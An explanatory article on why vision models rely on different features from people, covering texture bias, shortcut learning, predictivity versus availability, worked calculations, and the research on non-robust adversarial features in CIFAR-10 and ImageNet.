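# How the features machine-learning models rely on differ from those people perceive, and what follows for safety and legal liability

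## What it means for a person and a model to use different features

Feature mismatch is a difference between the features people use for a task and those a machine-learning model uses. A feature is any measurable property of an input that a person or a model can use to reach a decision, such as the outline of an ear, the colour of a background or the brightness of one pixel. Mismatch can occur with sound, text or any other data, but the evidence is strongest for images because researchers can show the same picture to people and to a model and compare the answers.

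Anyone can tell that a photograph of a Sphynx, a hairless breed of cat, shows a cat, but Robbins writes in *AI's vision problem*, an article for general readers, that many AI vision systems would label it an elephant. A person recognizes the cat by its shape, which is the same with or without fur, while the model relies on surface texture, and bare, creased skin is far more common in pictures of elephants than in pictures of cats. Robbins adds that a system that relied on shape might still get the Sphynx wrong, but would more likely mistake it for a similarly built animal, such as a tiger.

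Robbins reports no experiment on the photograph, but Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested a laboratory version in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used software to repaint a photograph of a tabby cat with the texture of elephant skin while keeping the cat's shape. They then tested ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in a thousand labelled categories. The model gave the original photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat and the repainted one a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. The researchers made 1,280 such hybrids. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

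Newer models vary in how much they rely on shape or texture. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the recent image models it covered could separate an object from its background by shape, and several did so just as well after the researchers randomised the textures. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), however, found that standard image models still followed texture over shape when the two conflicted. The elephant error therefore depends on the model and its training, and nobody should assume that all models make it.

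### How a classifier learns, and what a label leaves out

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) explains the principle with a map of two invented countries. The input is a point's longitude and latitude, and the task is to name the country. A single artificial neuron is a small mathematical function. It multiplies each coordinate by a number called a weight, adds a constant, and returns a value near 0 for one country or near 1 for the other, in effect dividing the map with a straight line.

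The line starts in a random position. Training feeds the neuron points whose country is known and, after each wrong answer, adjusts the weights and the constant slightly to move the line towards the misplaced point. After many rounds the line lies close to the real border, and the neuron can sort points it was not trained on. An image classifier works the same way, with more numbers and many connected neurons. A grey picture of 50 by 50 pixels is a list of 2,500 brightness values, so it is one point in a space of 2,500 dimensions, and training shifts a complicated boundary until the cat pictures lie on one side of it.

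In symbols, training looks for the settings of a classifier f that make this average small:

(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is its label, and L is a penalty that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the label. No term in the sum refers to any part of the picture. Suppose most of the cats in the examples are lying on sofas. A classifier that responds to cats' ears and a classifier that responds to sofas will get much the same penalty, because both answer "cat" where the label is "cat". The label doesn't specify which feature should lead to that answer. A child who learns the word "elephant" connects it, as Robbins points out, with what the child knows about animals, sizes and habitats. The classifier's training includes none of that unless someone adds it. Which of the available features the classifier learns to use depends largely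 on how easy each is to learn.

### Why an ordinary test does not reveal the feature

Developers usually split a set of pictures at random, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. The test pictures are new to the model, but they were collected from the same source under the same conditions, so any regularity in the training pictures holds in the test pictures too.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy problem to show how little a test on pictures like the training pictures can reveal about which features a network uses. A small network had to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify them by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All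 three rules work equally well on similar pictures, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers put the stars and moons in other positions, the network's accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had relied on position.

The second test is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data gathered under conditions different from those of training. It exposes only the rules that its particular change disrupts. Moving the shapes exposes a rule about position, but a classifier that counts pixels would still pass and would fail only if someone varied the sizes. So a good score on one out-of-distribution test is weaker evidence than it may look.

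Position in this example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Grass is the usual example from real photographs. Most pictures of cows show pasture, so a model that detects grass does well on them but fails on a cow on a beach. A hospital's marker on an X-ray can also be a shortcut. The cow's own body is a core feature, one that belongs to the thing being identified. Texture has properties of both. An elephant's skin belongs to the elephant, but a model that relies only on skin fails on a hairless cat. The data don't determine which rule is right. Position would have been the correct answer for a person who wanted to sort pictures by layout, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

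### What people go by

Theories of human object recognition agree that shape matters most, as Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) observed in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, but they disagree on how the brain represents it. People can still recognise an object when much of the picture is removed, provided the overall shape survives. A plain black silhouette of a bear is easy to name, while a photograph of a bear cut up and rearranged is much harder, even with the fur and the background still there. Human accuracy dropped to 28% when Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, disrupted the overall shape of objects but kept the local pieces of contour. Children already favour shape when they learn names. In the studies that *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features*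 reviews, they extend a made-up name for a new object to things of the same shape sooner than to things of the same colour, texture or size.

Shape includes the arrangement of parts. In *Recognition-by-Components*, Biederman (1987) proposed that vision divides an object at its deep inward curves into simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders and cones, and matches both the volumes and their layout against memory. For example, a cylinder with a curved handle on its side is a cup, but with the same handle over the top it is a pail. On this theory, two or three correctly arranged volumes are enough to recognise an object quickly, even if it is partly hidden or turned to an unfamiliar angle. Colour and texture usually matter less, but people probably identify sand and water by their surface, and a scrap of fabric can be enough to find a particular shirt in a laundry pile. In the cat-and-elephant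 experiments, people recognised nearly all the pictures that showed texture alone. They differ from ResNet-50 in how much weight they give texture when shape contradicts it.

Surroundings also affect how people recognise objects. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* describes how people recognise a car more easily on a road than on a lake, and how a scene can make an object recognisable when it is too degraded to identify alone. In *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021) briefly showed people objects superimposed on scenes. Participants named objects that fitted the scene, such as perfume in a bathroom, more accurately than objects that didn't, such as a pinecone. Unfitting scenes made naming worse than a neutral background did, while fitting scenes gave no reliable advantage over it. So people also use background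 in something like the way a model uses grass to identify a cow, but their answers depend on it far less, and they still recognise a cow on a beach.

People also sort objects by what they are for. *The nature of label-induced categories* gives the example of knives, wrenches, toothbrushes and pens, which have roughly the same shape and length but which people sort into separate kinds by function. Older children and adults put function above shape when they know the function, so they count slippers that look like rabbits as slippers, an example *Beyond the Shape of Things* uses to show how shape can mislead. Knowledge of kinds also affects which things seem alike. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) describe a task in which people and models pick the odd one out of three pictures. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but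 most vision models picked the cat because of background colour and texture.

### Four ways the features can fall

For any task, people and a model may both use a feature, only people may use it, only the model may use it although people could see it, or people may be unable to perceive it at all. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of shared use and of use by the model alone in breast-cancer screening. Ten radiologists and five trained networks read the same 720 examinations, with the mammograms blurred to nine levels, from none to severe. Blurring removes fine detail, so an observer whose performance drops must have been using that detail.

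For microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that look like white specks, the radiologists and the networks both got worse. Both relied on fine detail here, although the networks also used some from outside the areas that radiologists had marked as suspicious.

For soft-tissue lesions, which are larger and less sharply localised, blurring impaired the networks but barely affected the radiologists. The networks relied on detail that the radiologists did not need, most of it outside the suspicious areas. The radiologists could have seen this detail, because most of the blur settings were at or above the level that earlier research had found visible to them. The study had only about 30 malignant soft-tissue cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result held for both network designs the researchers tried.

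People use the arrangement of parts to recognize objects, but some models do not. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches, which form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An observer must name both pictures correctly to score, and local texture cannot help because it is identical in both. One model scored 23.61% and another 77.78%, although their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was nearly equal, at 76.35% and 74.96%. The best models came close to human scores. Whether only people use a feature therefore depends on the model, and accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to it.

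Some features, such as ultrasound, are beyond human perception. Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman (2018), in *People and AI See Things Differently*, cite researchers who used ultrasound to give voice assistants commands that microphones detect but people cannot hear. Images also contain fine pixel patterns that people can barely see but that help predict the label.

### A feature people miss may still be a real signal

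A feature that people do not use is not necessarily a shortcut. *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* reports on radiologists who rated their overall impression of mammograms taken years before any lesion was visible. They separated the women who later developed cancer from the others considerably better after the researchers filtered out the coarsest variation in brightness, with d′, the standard measure of discrimination, rising by 0.646. The filtering did not worsen their performance on mammograms with visible abnormalities. The early sign was already in the unfiltered images, but the radiologists made poor use of it until the filter made it easier to detect. A model that picked up the same sign would be using a core feature, since the sign comes from the tissue itself.

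Whether people can see a feature is thus a poor guide to whether it is sound. Grass, for example, is obvious to everyone, but a model that relies on it is using a shortcut. Better evidence is whether the feature still predicts the label under new conditions, and whether a known mechanism, such as tumour growth, connects the two. These checks do not always give an answer. When Makino and colleagues trained networks on blurred mammograms, the networks separated malignant from non-malignant soft-tissue cases about as well as they did without the blurring. The networks therefore did not need the fine detail, but this does not show that the detail is spurious. Moreover, one of the main reasons to use a model in medicine is that it can use features doctors do not.

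### Errors in unexpected places

Anyone who relies on a model needs some idea of when it will fail, and people tend to judge this by what they find hard themselves. They expect a model to have more trouble with a blurred or half-hidden sign than with a clear one. These expectations are less reliable when the model uses different features from the ones people use. A driver recognises a vandalised stop sign by its shape and its place at the junction, while a model that relies on pixel patterns may, in Robbins's example, group it with billboards.

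Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared people's and models' errors on pictures distorted in many ways, such as by blur or reduced contrast. The models were usually more accurate than people on undistorted pictures. But no model matched people in which pictures it got wrong as closely as people matched each other. On moderately distorted pictures, however, when a person and a model both erred, several models gave the same wrong answer as the person nearly as often as a second person would.

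A person supervising a model may miss its errors because the cases it gets wrong can look easy to the person, who then has no reason to look twice. But if people and models err on different cases, each could also correct the other. Amershi and colleagues cite a simulated partnership in breast-cancer diagnosis that cut human error by as much as 85%, though the simulation assumed perfect knowledge of whether to follow the doctor or the machine in each case.

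## Why training picks features a person would not

A model can learn a shortcut only if the training data contain one, and the way people gather data usually puts it there. Photographers find camels in deserts, so their pictures of camels also show sand. A shop may take all its pictures of a given product on one table in one afternoon, and a laboratory may run all its samples of a given alloy on one machine with the same settings. Within each collection, the sand, the table or the machine's noise can then predict the label, though nobody intended it to.

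Researchers build such regularities into data sets to study them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses Waterbirds, among other image sets. Waterbirds combines land birds and water birds from one collection of photographs with land and water backgrounds from another, so the researcher decides how often bird and background match. If they match in 95% of the pictures, a model that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. The other 5%, such as pictures of ducks in a forest, are counterexamples, meaning training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They are the only evidence in the data against the shortcut, and an ordinary collection may have very few of them.

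### One sufficient feature can be enough

Any feature that leads to right answers lowers the training penalty, and training changes the model less as its answers improve. With the logistic loss, a common penalty for choosing between two classes, each example changes the model's weights in proportion to the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong answer. That probability is 0.01 for an example the model gets right with 99% confidence and 0.5 for one on which it is undecided, so the first has about a fiftieth of the effect. Once a model can confidently identify most of the cows by the pasture around them, those pictures have little further effect on it, and it may never learn what a cow looks like.

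Shah and colleagues tested an extreme case of this in 2020. They joined a handwritten digit and a small photograph into one picture. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to get every answer right, but the networks used only the digit, and their predictions stayed the same when the researchers replaced the photograph. Larger networks, averages of several networks and training on deliberately disturbed pictures all gave the same result. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which describes the experiment and takes it up again, reports networks that did use the photographs, with a method that works on the strongest components of a network's weights.

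The model relied on the digit because a 0 and a 1 are easier to tell apart than a car and a truck. Accuracy can't explain the preference, because either half of the image was enough to predict the label correctly every time.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish these influences as predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how often a feature alone gives the right label, so with two equally common classes a useless feature has a predictivity of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Availability is how easily a learning algorithm can pick up the feature. Large or high-contrast features, for instance, can be easier to pick up.

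Predictivity is easy to calculate, but availability has no agreed formula. Most attempts to write one start from simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before complicated ones, but researchers disagree about what counts as simple. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several proposed measures, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes, the number of parameters a model needs to represent the function, and the length of the shortest program that computes it. Paren expects these measures to agree closely outside specially constructed cases.

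Simplicity bias is also a large part of why neural networks work. In one of Paren's experiments, the inputs were strings of 16 bits, labelled by a fixed rule. After training on about an eighth of the possible strings, the networks classified the rest perfectly. They could have satisfied the training goal by memorising the examples, but they learned the rule. The same bias does harm when the simplest rule that fits the data is a shortcut.

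### A calculation with two features

A small example shows how a model can rely more on an available feature early in training and more on a predictive one later. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature matches the label's sign 95% of the time and has an amplitude of 1, so its value is +1 or −1. The shortcut matches it 90% of the time and has an amplitude of 10, so its value is +10 or −10. The model is logistic regression, in effect the single neuron from the map of two countries with the neuron's constant removed. It converts the weighted sum of the features, called the score, into a probability, and answers +1 when the score is positive.

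Both weights start at zero. The model is then undecided about every example, and all examples push equally hard. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average of the label times the feature's value. For a feature with amplitude a and predictivity p, this average is a(2p − 1), since the feature agrees with the label in a share p of the examples and disagrees in the rest. The score multiplies the weight by the feature's value again, which brings in a second factor of a. Each feature's share of the score after one step is therefore proportional to

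a² (2p − 1)

This gives 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the core feature and 100 × 0.8 = 80 for the shortcut. The shortcut counts about 89 times as much, so the model follows it whenever the two disagree.

The outcome reverses if training continues until the penalty reaches its minimum. If the features are independent given the label, so that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other, the best possible score adds up their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and amplitude no longer matters.

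| | Core feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Predictivity | 95% | 90% |
| Amplitude | 1 | 10 |
| Relative share of the score after one step | 0.9 | 80 |
| Share of the score at the optimum | 2.94 | 2.20 |
| Weight at the optimum | 2.94 | 0.22 |

When the features disagree, the fully trained model now follows the core feature, with a probability of about 68%. Its accuracy is 95%, up from 90% after the first step.

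Real training stops somewhere between these two points. The shortcut's large amplitude brings its share of the score close to 2.20 quickly. By then the average probability that the model gives to the wrong answer has dropped from 0.5 to 0.18, so the core feature's weight grows at only 36% of its initial speed. It keeps growing, but a developer who ends training early will have a model that relies mostly on the shortcut. Many training procedures also penalise large weights, which mainly affects the core feature because it needs a weight of 2.94, while the shortcut needs only 0.22.

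The example is simpler than real image classification in three ways. First, its features are separate numbers, so a developer who knew about them could divide the shortcut by ten and remove its advantage in amplitude. In an image, a background has a large effect because it covers many pixels, and rescaling it requires knowing which pixels are background. Second, the core feature in the example is a single number, while a bird's shape is a relation among many pixels that the model has to work out. Third, and most importantly, the example uses logistic regression, which lacks the hidden layers between input and output that let a neural network combine features in complicated ways.

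### What hidden layers do

Hermann and colleagues tested networks with and without such layers on artificial data, where they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example had two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, and the sign of each number indicated one of the two classes. They made a feature more predictive by moving its averages for the two classes further apart. The core feature matched the correct class 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so 50% to 90% of the time.

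The researchers set availability when they converted the two numbers into an input of 100 numbers. They either multiplied one feature by a larger factor, as in the calculation above, or passed it through a series of random nonlinear layers, so that a network would have to undo a more complicated transformation to recover it. Neither operation changed how often the feature was right.

The researchers trained each network on 3,200 examples, then tested it on 900 new inputs that covered all combinations of the two features evenly. They used the answers to calculate how much the network relied on the shortcut relative to the core feature. Because the two features were correlated, even the statistically best classifier would use the shortcut somewhat, so the researchers subtracted that classifier's reliance and called the difference shortcut bias. It runs from −1 to +1, and zero means that the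 network relied on the shortcut as much as the best classifier would.

The standard network had eight layers of 128 units each. When both features predicted the label equally well, it relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, the network relied on it more than on the core feature, even though the shortcut was right less often. One trained network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The second way of setting availability gave the same result, with networks relying more on a feature that was easy to recover than on one behind several random layers.

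The researchers then changed the network and kept the data the same. Deeper networks showed more bias when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's amplitude. In another comparison, they varied only the activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input before passing on the result. Linear networks, whose units pass their input on unchanged, had little bias. Networks with either of two standard nonlinear functions had clearly more, and a single hidden layer of these units was enough to produce the effect.

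They also derived this difference mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In a linear network, changing a feature's amplitude changes the size of the prediction but not its pattern across inputs, so neither feature gains an advantage. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, the prediction is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ. Here a is the amplitude and μ is the distance of the class averages from zero, which grows with predictivity. A predictivity of 95% corresponds to a μ of 1.64, and 90% to 1.28. By this formula, a shortcut that is right 90% of the time influences the prediction more than a core feature that is right 95% of the time once the shortcut's amplitude exceeds about 1.3 times the core feature's. The derivation relies on several approximations, including a simplified formula for the ReLU network,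 and gives only the direction of the bias, not its size.

### The same effect in pictures

In photographs, a feature's amplitude corresponds roughly to the area it covers. Hermann and colleagues drew pictures of a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape carried one feature. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50 network described earlier, and made the circle up to five times as large as the square. The network relied more on the circle as it grew. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network relied more on the circle than on the square even when the square predicted the correct label better.

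Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may help explain why models rely on them. On Waterbirds, the researchers kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 got much worse at classifying birds on the wrong background, while the best possible classifier would have changed far less. Predictivity alone therefore does not fully explain the network's errors. The network relied more on the bird when the bird was larger, or when the researchers partly removed the background, blurred it, covered it with noise or turned it grey.

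Some of these results also held when the researchers took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, froze it, and trained only a new final layer on the birds. This network also responded to changes in the background's availability, although the earlier training seemed to help. The researchers found a similar bias in a network trained to predict whether people had labelled a photographed face "attractive", which relied too much on whether the person was smiling. That case is less clear than the birds, because a smile may be part of what people find attractive.

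### Counterexamples and the length of training

The two-feature calculation predicts that a core feature will overtake a shortcut if training lasts long enough, but networks in the experiments showed a bias after 100 passes through the data. Work from 2026 suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the number of counterexamples.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved what happens in one such case. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s, and its label is +1 when the first two values differ. Neither value predicts the label alone, so the network must combine them. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples. Early in training, the network's response to the shortcut grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to ½ − λ, which is half the factor 2p − 1 from the calculation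 above.

When counterexamples are extremely rare, the shortcut also hinders learning of the core rule. The network soon gets nearly all examples right with high confidence, so training makes smaller changes to its weights, and its response to the core rule almost stops growing. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on counterexamples, even when there is enough data for the network to learn the core rule if the shortcut were absent.

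The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, the network later learned the core rule and classified both groups correctly, but it kept the shortcut in a separate set of neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula for how fast the core rule grows in a simplified, single-neuron model after the shortcut has settled: 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of counterexamples. The rate is 0.40 with 10% counterexamples and 0.09 with 1%, so the model needs more than four times as long with 1%.

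*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a process that can favour the core feature. Once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it hardly change the weights, so the few counterexamples account for more of the remaining change. In sufficiently capable models, this can overcome the bias towards the shortcut. The two accounts are compatible, because the remaining changes may be so small that overcoming the bias would take longer than anyone is willing to train the model.

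Training settings also affect which features a network relies on. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), networks that took larger training steps relied less on a shortcut, probably because, with larger steps, a misclassified counterexample changed the network enough to undo some of what it had learned about the shortcut.

### When more data helps

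More data brings more counterexamples to a shortcut, but it does not always lead to better features. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus a list of its exceptions. A shortcut that is wrong 10% of the time leaves 10 exceptions in 100 examples and 10,000 in 100,000. A complicated rule without exceptions takes longer to write down, so it gives the shorter total description only when there is enough data. In their tests on partly artificial data, neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order the theory predicts. The theory also implies that more data can do harm if the complex feature that becomes worth learning is unreliable.

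Paren examined how this depends on the type of network by comparing simple fully connected networks, like those Hermann and colleagues used, with transformers, the design behind most current language models. Each feature was a string of bits, and the label depended on whether the number of ones at secret positions was odd or even. Longer strings made a feature less available, and random errors in the labels made it less predictive. Transformers performed better than the fully connected networks when predictivity was low, but worse when availability was low.

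In tests with two competing features, both types of network learned to use the more predictive one whenever they had at least 80,000 examples, so availability does not always override predictivity. But in a harder test, Paren combined five short features, each right 60% of the time, with one long feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both types of network mostly failed to use the perfect feature once it was ten bits or longer. An unlimited supply of new examples helped the fully connected networks but often made the transformers worse.

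The length of training explains part of this. With one 18-bit feature and a fixed number of training steps, a transformer trained on 8,000 examples classified 76% of new examples correctly, while one trained on 80,000 classified 50% correctly, no better than guessing. When Paren increased the number of steps in line with the data, accuracy with the larger set rose to 100%. The comparison between the two types of network is less certain, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings. The networks were also small and the task artificial, so we don't know whether large models trained on photographs follow the same pattern.

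### Two accurate networks, one of them reading noise

In the two-feature calculation, the model that follows the shortcut is right less often, so its accuracy partly reveals the problem. When two features predict the label about equally well, as shape and position did for the stars and moons, accuracy does not reveal it. This has happened with a scientific instrument.

X-ray diffraction reveals how the atoms in a material are arranged. Regular layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly at particular angles, and these reflections, called Bragg reflections, show which crystal structures are present. Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University trained two neural networks to estimate the amounts of two crystal structures in a common titanium alloy. They published the work in *Communications Materials* in October 2026, and Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study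 indicates* summarises it.

Both networks had first learned from the everyday photographs in ImageNet, and one had then trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then trained both on the same 250 real patterns. Radar Digital reports that both were highly accurate in conventional tests but gives no figures. The researchers then tested how well the networks withstood changes to the patterns and mapped which parts of each pattern affected the answers. The network trained on simulated patterns relied on the Bragg reflections, while the other relied on background texture and pixel noise.

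Noise can help on new patterns only if it varies with the alloy's composition in that collection, perhaps because of how the laboratory made or measured its samples. The second network would then likely fail on patterns from another machine. The result also fits the idea of availability, since training on simulated patterns probably made the reflections easier for the first network to detect, and 250 real patterns were too few to do the same for the second.

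Networks that analyze diffraction patterns can avoid this problem. *Knowledge-Driven XRD Phase Identification via Multi-View Retrieval and Explanation* (2026) used attribution maps to examine a network that identifies crystal structures. These maps mark the parts of an input that most affected a model's output, and here they marked physically meaningful peaks.

### How people's learning differs

People also learn from what is easy to notice, but they learn under conditions that make many shortcuts less useful.

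A classifier usually has one task, so it can rely on any feature that helps with that task. A child uses vision to name a cup, reach for it, drink from it and find it in another room. The colour of the tablecloth might help the child name the cup at breakfast, but not pick it up. The cup's shape helps with all of these tasks, so a visual system that serves them all is more likely to represent shape.

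Children also act on what they see. A child who moves a cup from the table to the floor sees the same cup against a new background, a counterexample that a collection of photographs may lack. Walking around an object similarly changes the viewpoint and lighting while the object stays the same. A classifier trained on a fixed set of pictures cannot make these changes, so if every cow in the set stands on grass, it never sees one anywhere else during training.

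Finally, people get few labels. A child may hear the word "giraffe" only a few times, but by then has watched thousands of objects move, stop and disappear behind other things. The child already sees the giraffe as an object separate from the trees and attaches the word to that object. An image classifier that starts from random weights has to learn both what an object is and what it is called from the same labels.

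This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because researchers cannot limit a child's visual experience to a million labelled photographs. It suggests that a model's features should change with its training conditions. The diffraction networks fit that expectation, since adding one task with simulated patterns changed what the network used. Many newer models also learn from unlabelled pictures, video or several tasks at once, so the conditions described here distinguish people more sharply from conventional classifiers than from these newer models.

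## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

People can see the grass behind a cow, but models also rely on patterns too faint for people to notice. Researchers found these patterns through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a model get them wrong. An altered photograph of a dog looks the same as the original to a person, but the model may confidently classify it as a cat.

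Many researchers regarded these errors as flaws in the model, which might come from chance patterns in the training data or from the huge number of pixels in a picture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alteration often changes a feature that predicts the label in new pictures as well as in the training pictures. They called a predictive feature non-robust if a change too small for people to notice can reverse it.

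### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take a task with two classes and let the label y be +1 or −1. A feature is then any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. They call a feature ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

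where E stands for the average over all the data. With two equally common classes, the left side is the correlation between the feature and the label. It is 0 for a feature that gives no information about the label and 1 for a perfect one.

Now suppose that someone may add a change δ to the picture, chosen from a set Δ of permitted changes, for instance all those too small to notice. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

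E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

The minimum corresponds to the most harmful permitted change to each picture. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ of zero or more, so under the most harmful changes it points to the wrong class on average.

Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on Δ, which people choose to match what they can or cannot see. The ordinary training penalty doesn't include Δ, so it doesn't favor robust features.

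### Ten thousand weak features

Many weak signals can together form a pattern that is nearly invisible but highly predictive. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed this with an artificial task. Suppose each input contains 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 in the label's direction plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time.

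Averaging all 10,000 leaves the signal at 0.03 but divides the noise by 100, the square root of 10,000, which reduces it to 0.01. The signal is then three times the noise, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

Shifting every weak feature by 0.06 against the label changes each one by only 6% of its noise, so the shift would be hard to detect in any single feature. But it moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the average now predicts the wrong label about 99.9% of the time.

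The task also includes one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. A shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. The table gives each feature's accuracy and its usefulness by the formulas above, before and after the shift.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
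| Average of 10,000 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The average is more useful than the strong feature, but only the strong feature is robust, and no model can have both advantages in this task. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. Even if all the errors of a model with 99% accuracy fall among these cases, it must get at least four-fifths of them right, which it does by following the weak features. The shift makes an ordinary input look just like one of these cases from the other class, so the model then gives the other class's label at least four times out of five. Tsipras and colleagues proved that its accuracy under such an attack is at most 19%.

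Researchers disagree about whether models must also trade accuracy for robustness on real pictures. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the conflict is "not intrinsic" to image classification, because pictures from different classes in the usual test sets are far enough apart for a model to be both accurate and robust. The paper attributes the conflict to current training methods, which still reduce accuracy somewhat, as the experiments below show.

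### Removing the faint patterns from the training pictures

Ilyas and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including cats, birds and ships. In one experiment they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training photographs.

The researchers began with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses altered pictures to make a network rely mostly on robust features. For each training picture, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps, until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. They gave the result the original picture's label. The features that the robust network used then matched the label, while everything else came from the randomly chosen picture and had no connection with the label.

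They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on normal photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The attacks in the table are limited in total size. If spread evenly across the picture, the stronger one would change each colour value by about 1% of its range.

| Training | Normal photographs | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
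|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, stripped pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on stripped pictures withstood about half of the weaker attacks, although the researchers had changed only the pictures. So the original network's weakness came at least partly from the data.

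However, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that pictures stripped in this way are still far from free of non-robust features. When they repeated the experiment with a different kind of attack, a network trained on stripped pictures kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for one trained adversarially.

### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

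The other main experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify normal pictures. Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a wrong class for it, and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as that class. They then labeled the picture with the wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

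In one version, they chose the wrong class at random. In the other, they used the next class on the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every deer was labeled "dog". They repeated both versions on a part of ImageNet that they had grouped into nine broad classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
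| Altered pictures, labels moved by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The lower figure of 43.7% is the stronger evidence, because with random labels the alteration can also make a picture's visible features look very slightly more like the new class. Gabriel Goh showed in a published reply that a network can learn a little from this. But when every bird is labelled "cat", a network that learned the shape of a bird would call every normal bird a cat. A network that gets normal birds right must therefore have learned from the faint alterations.

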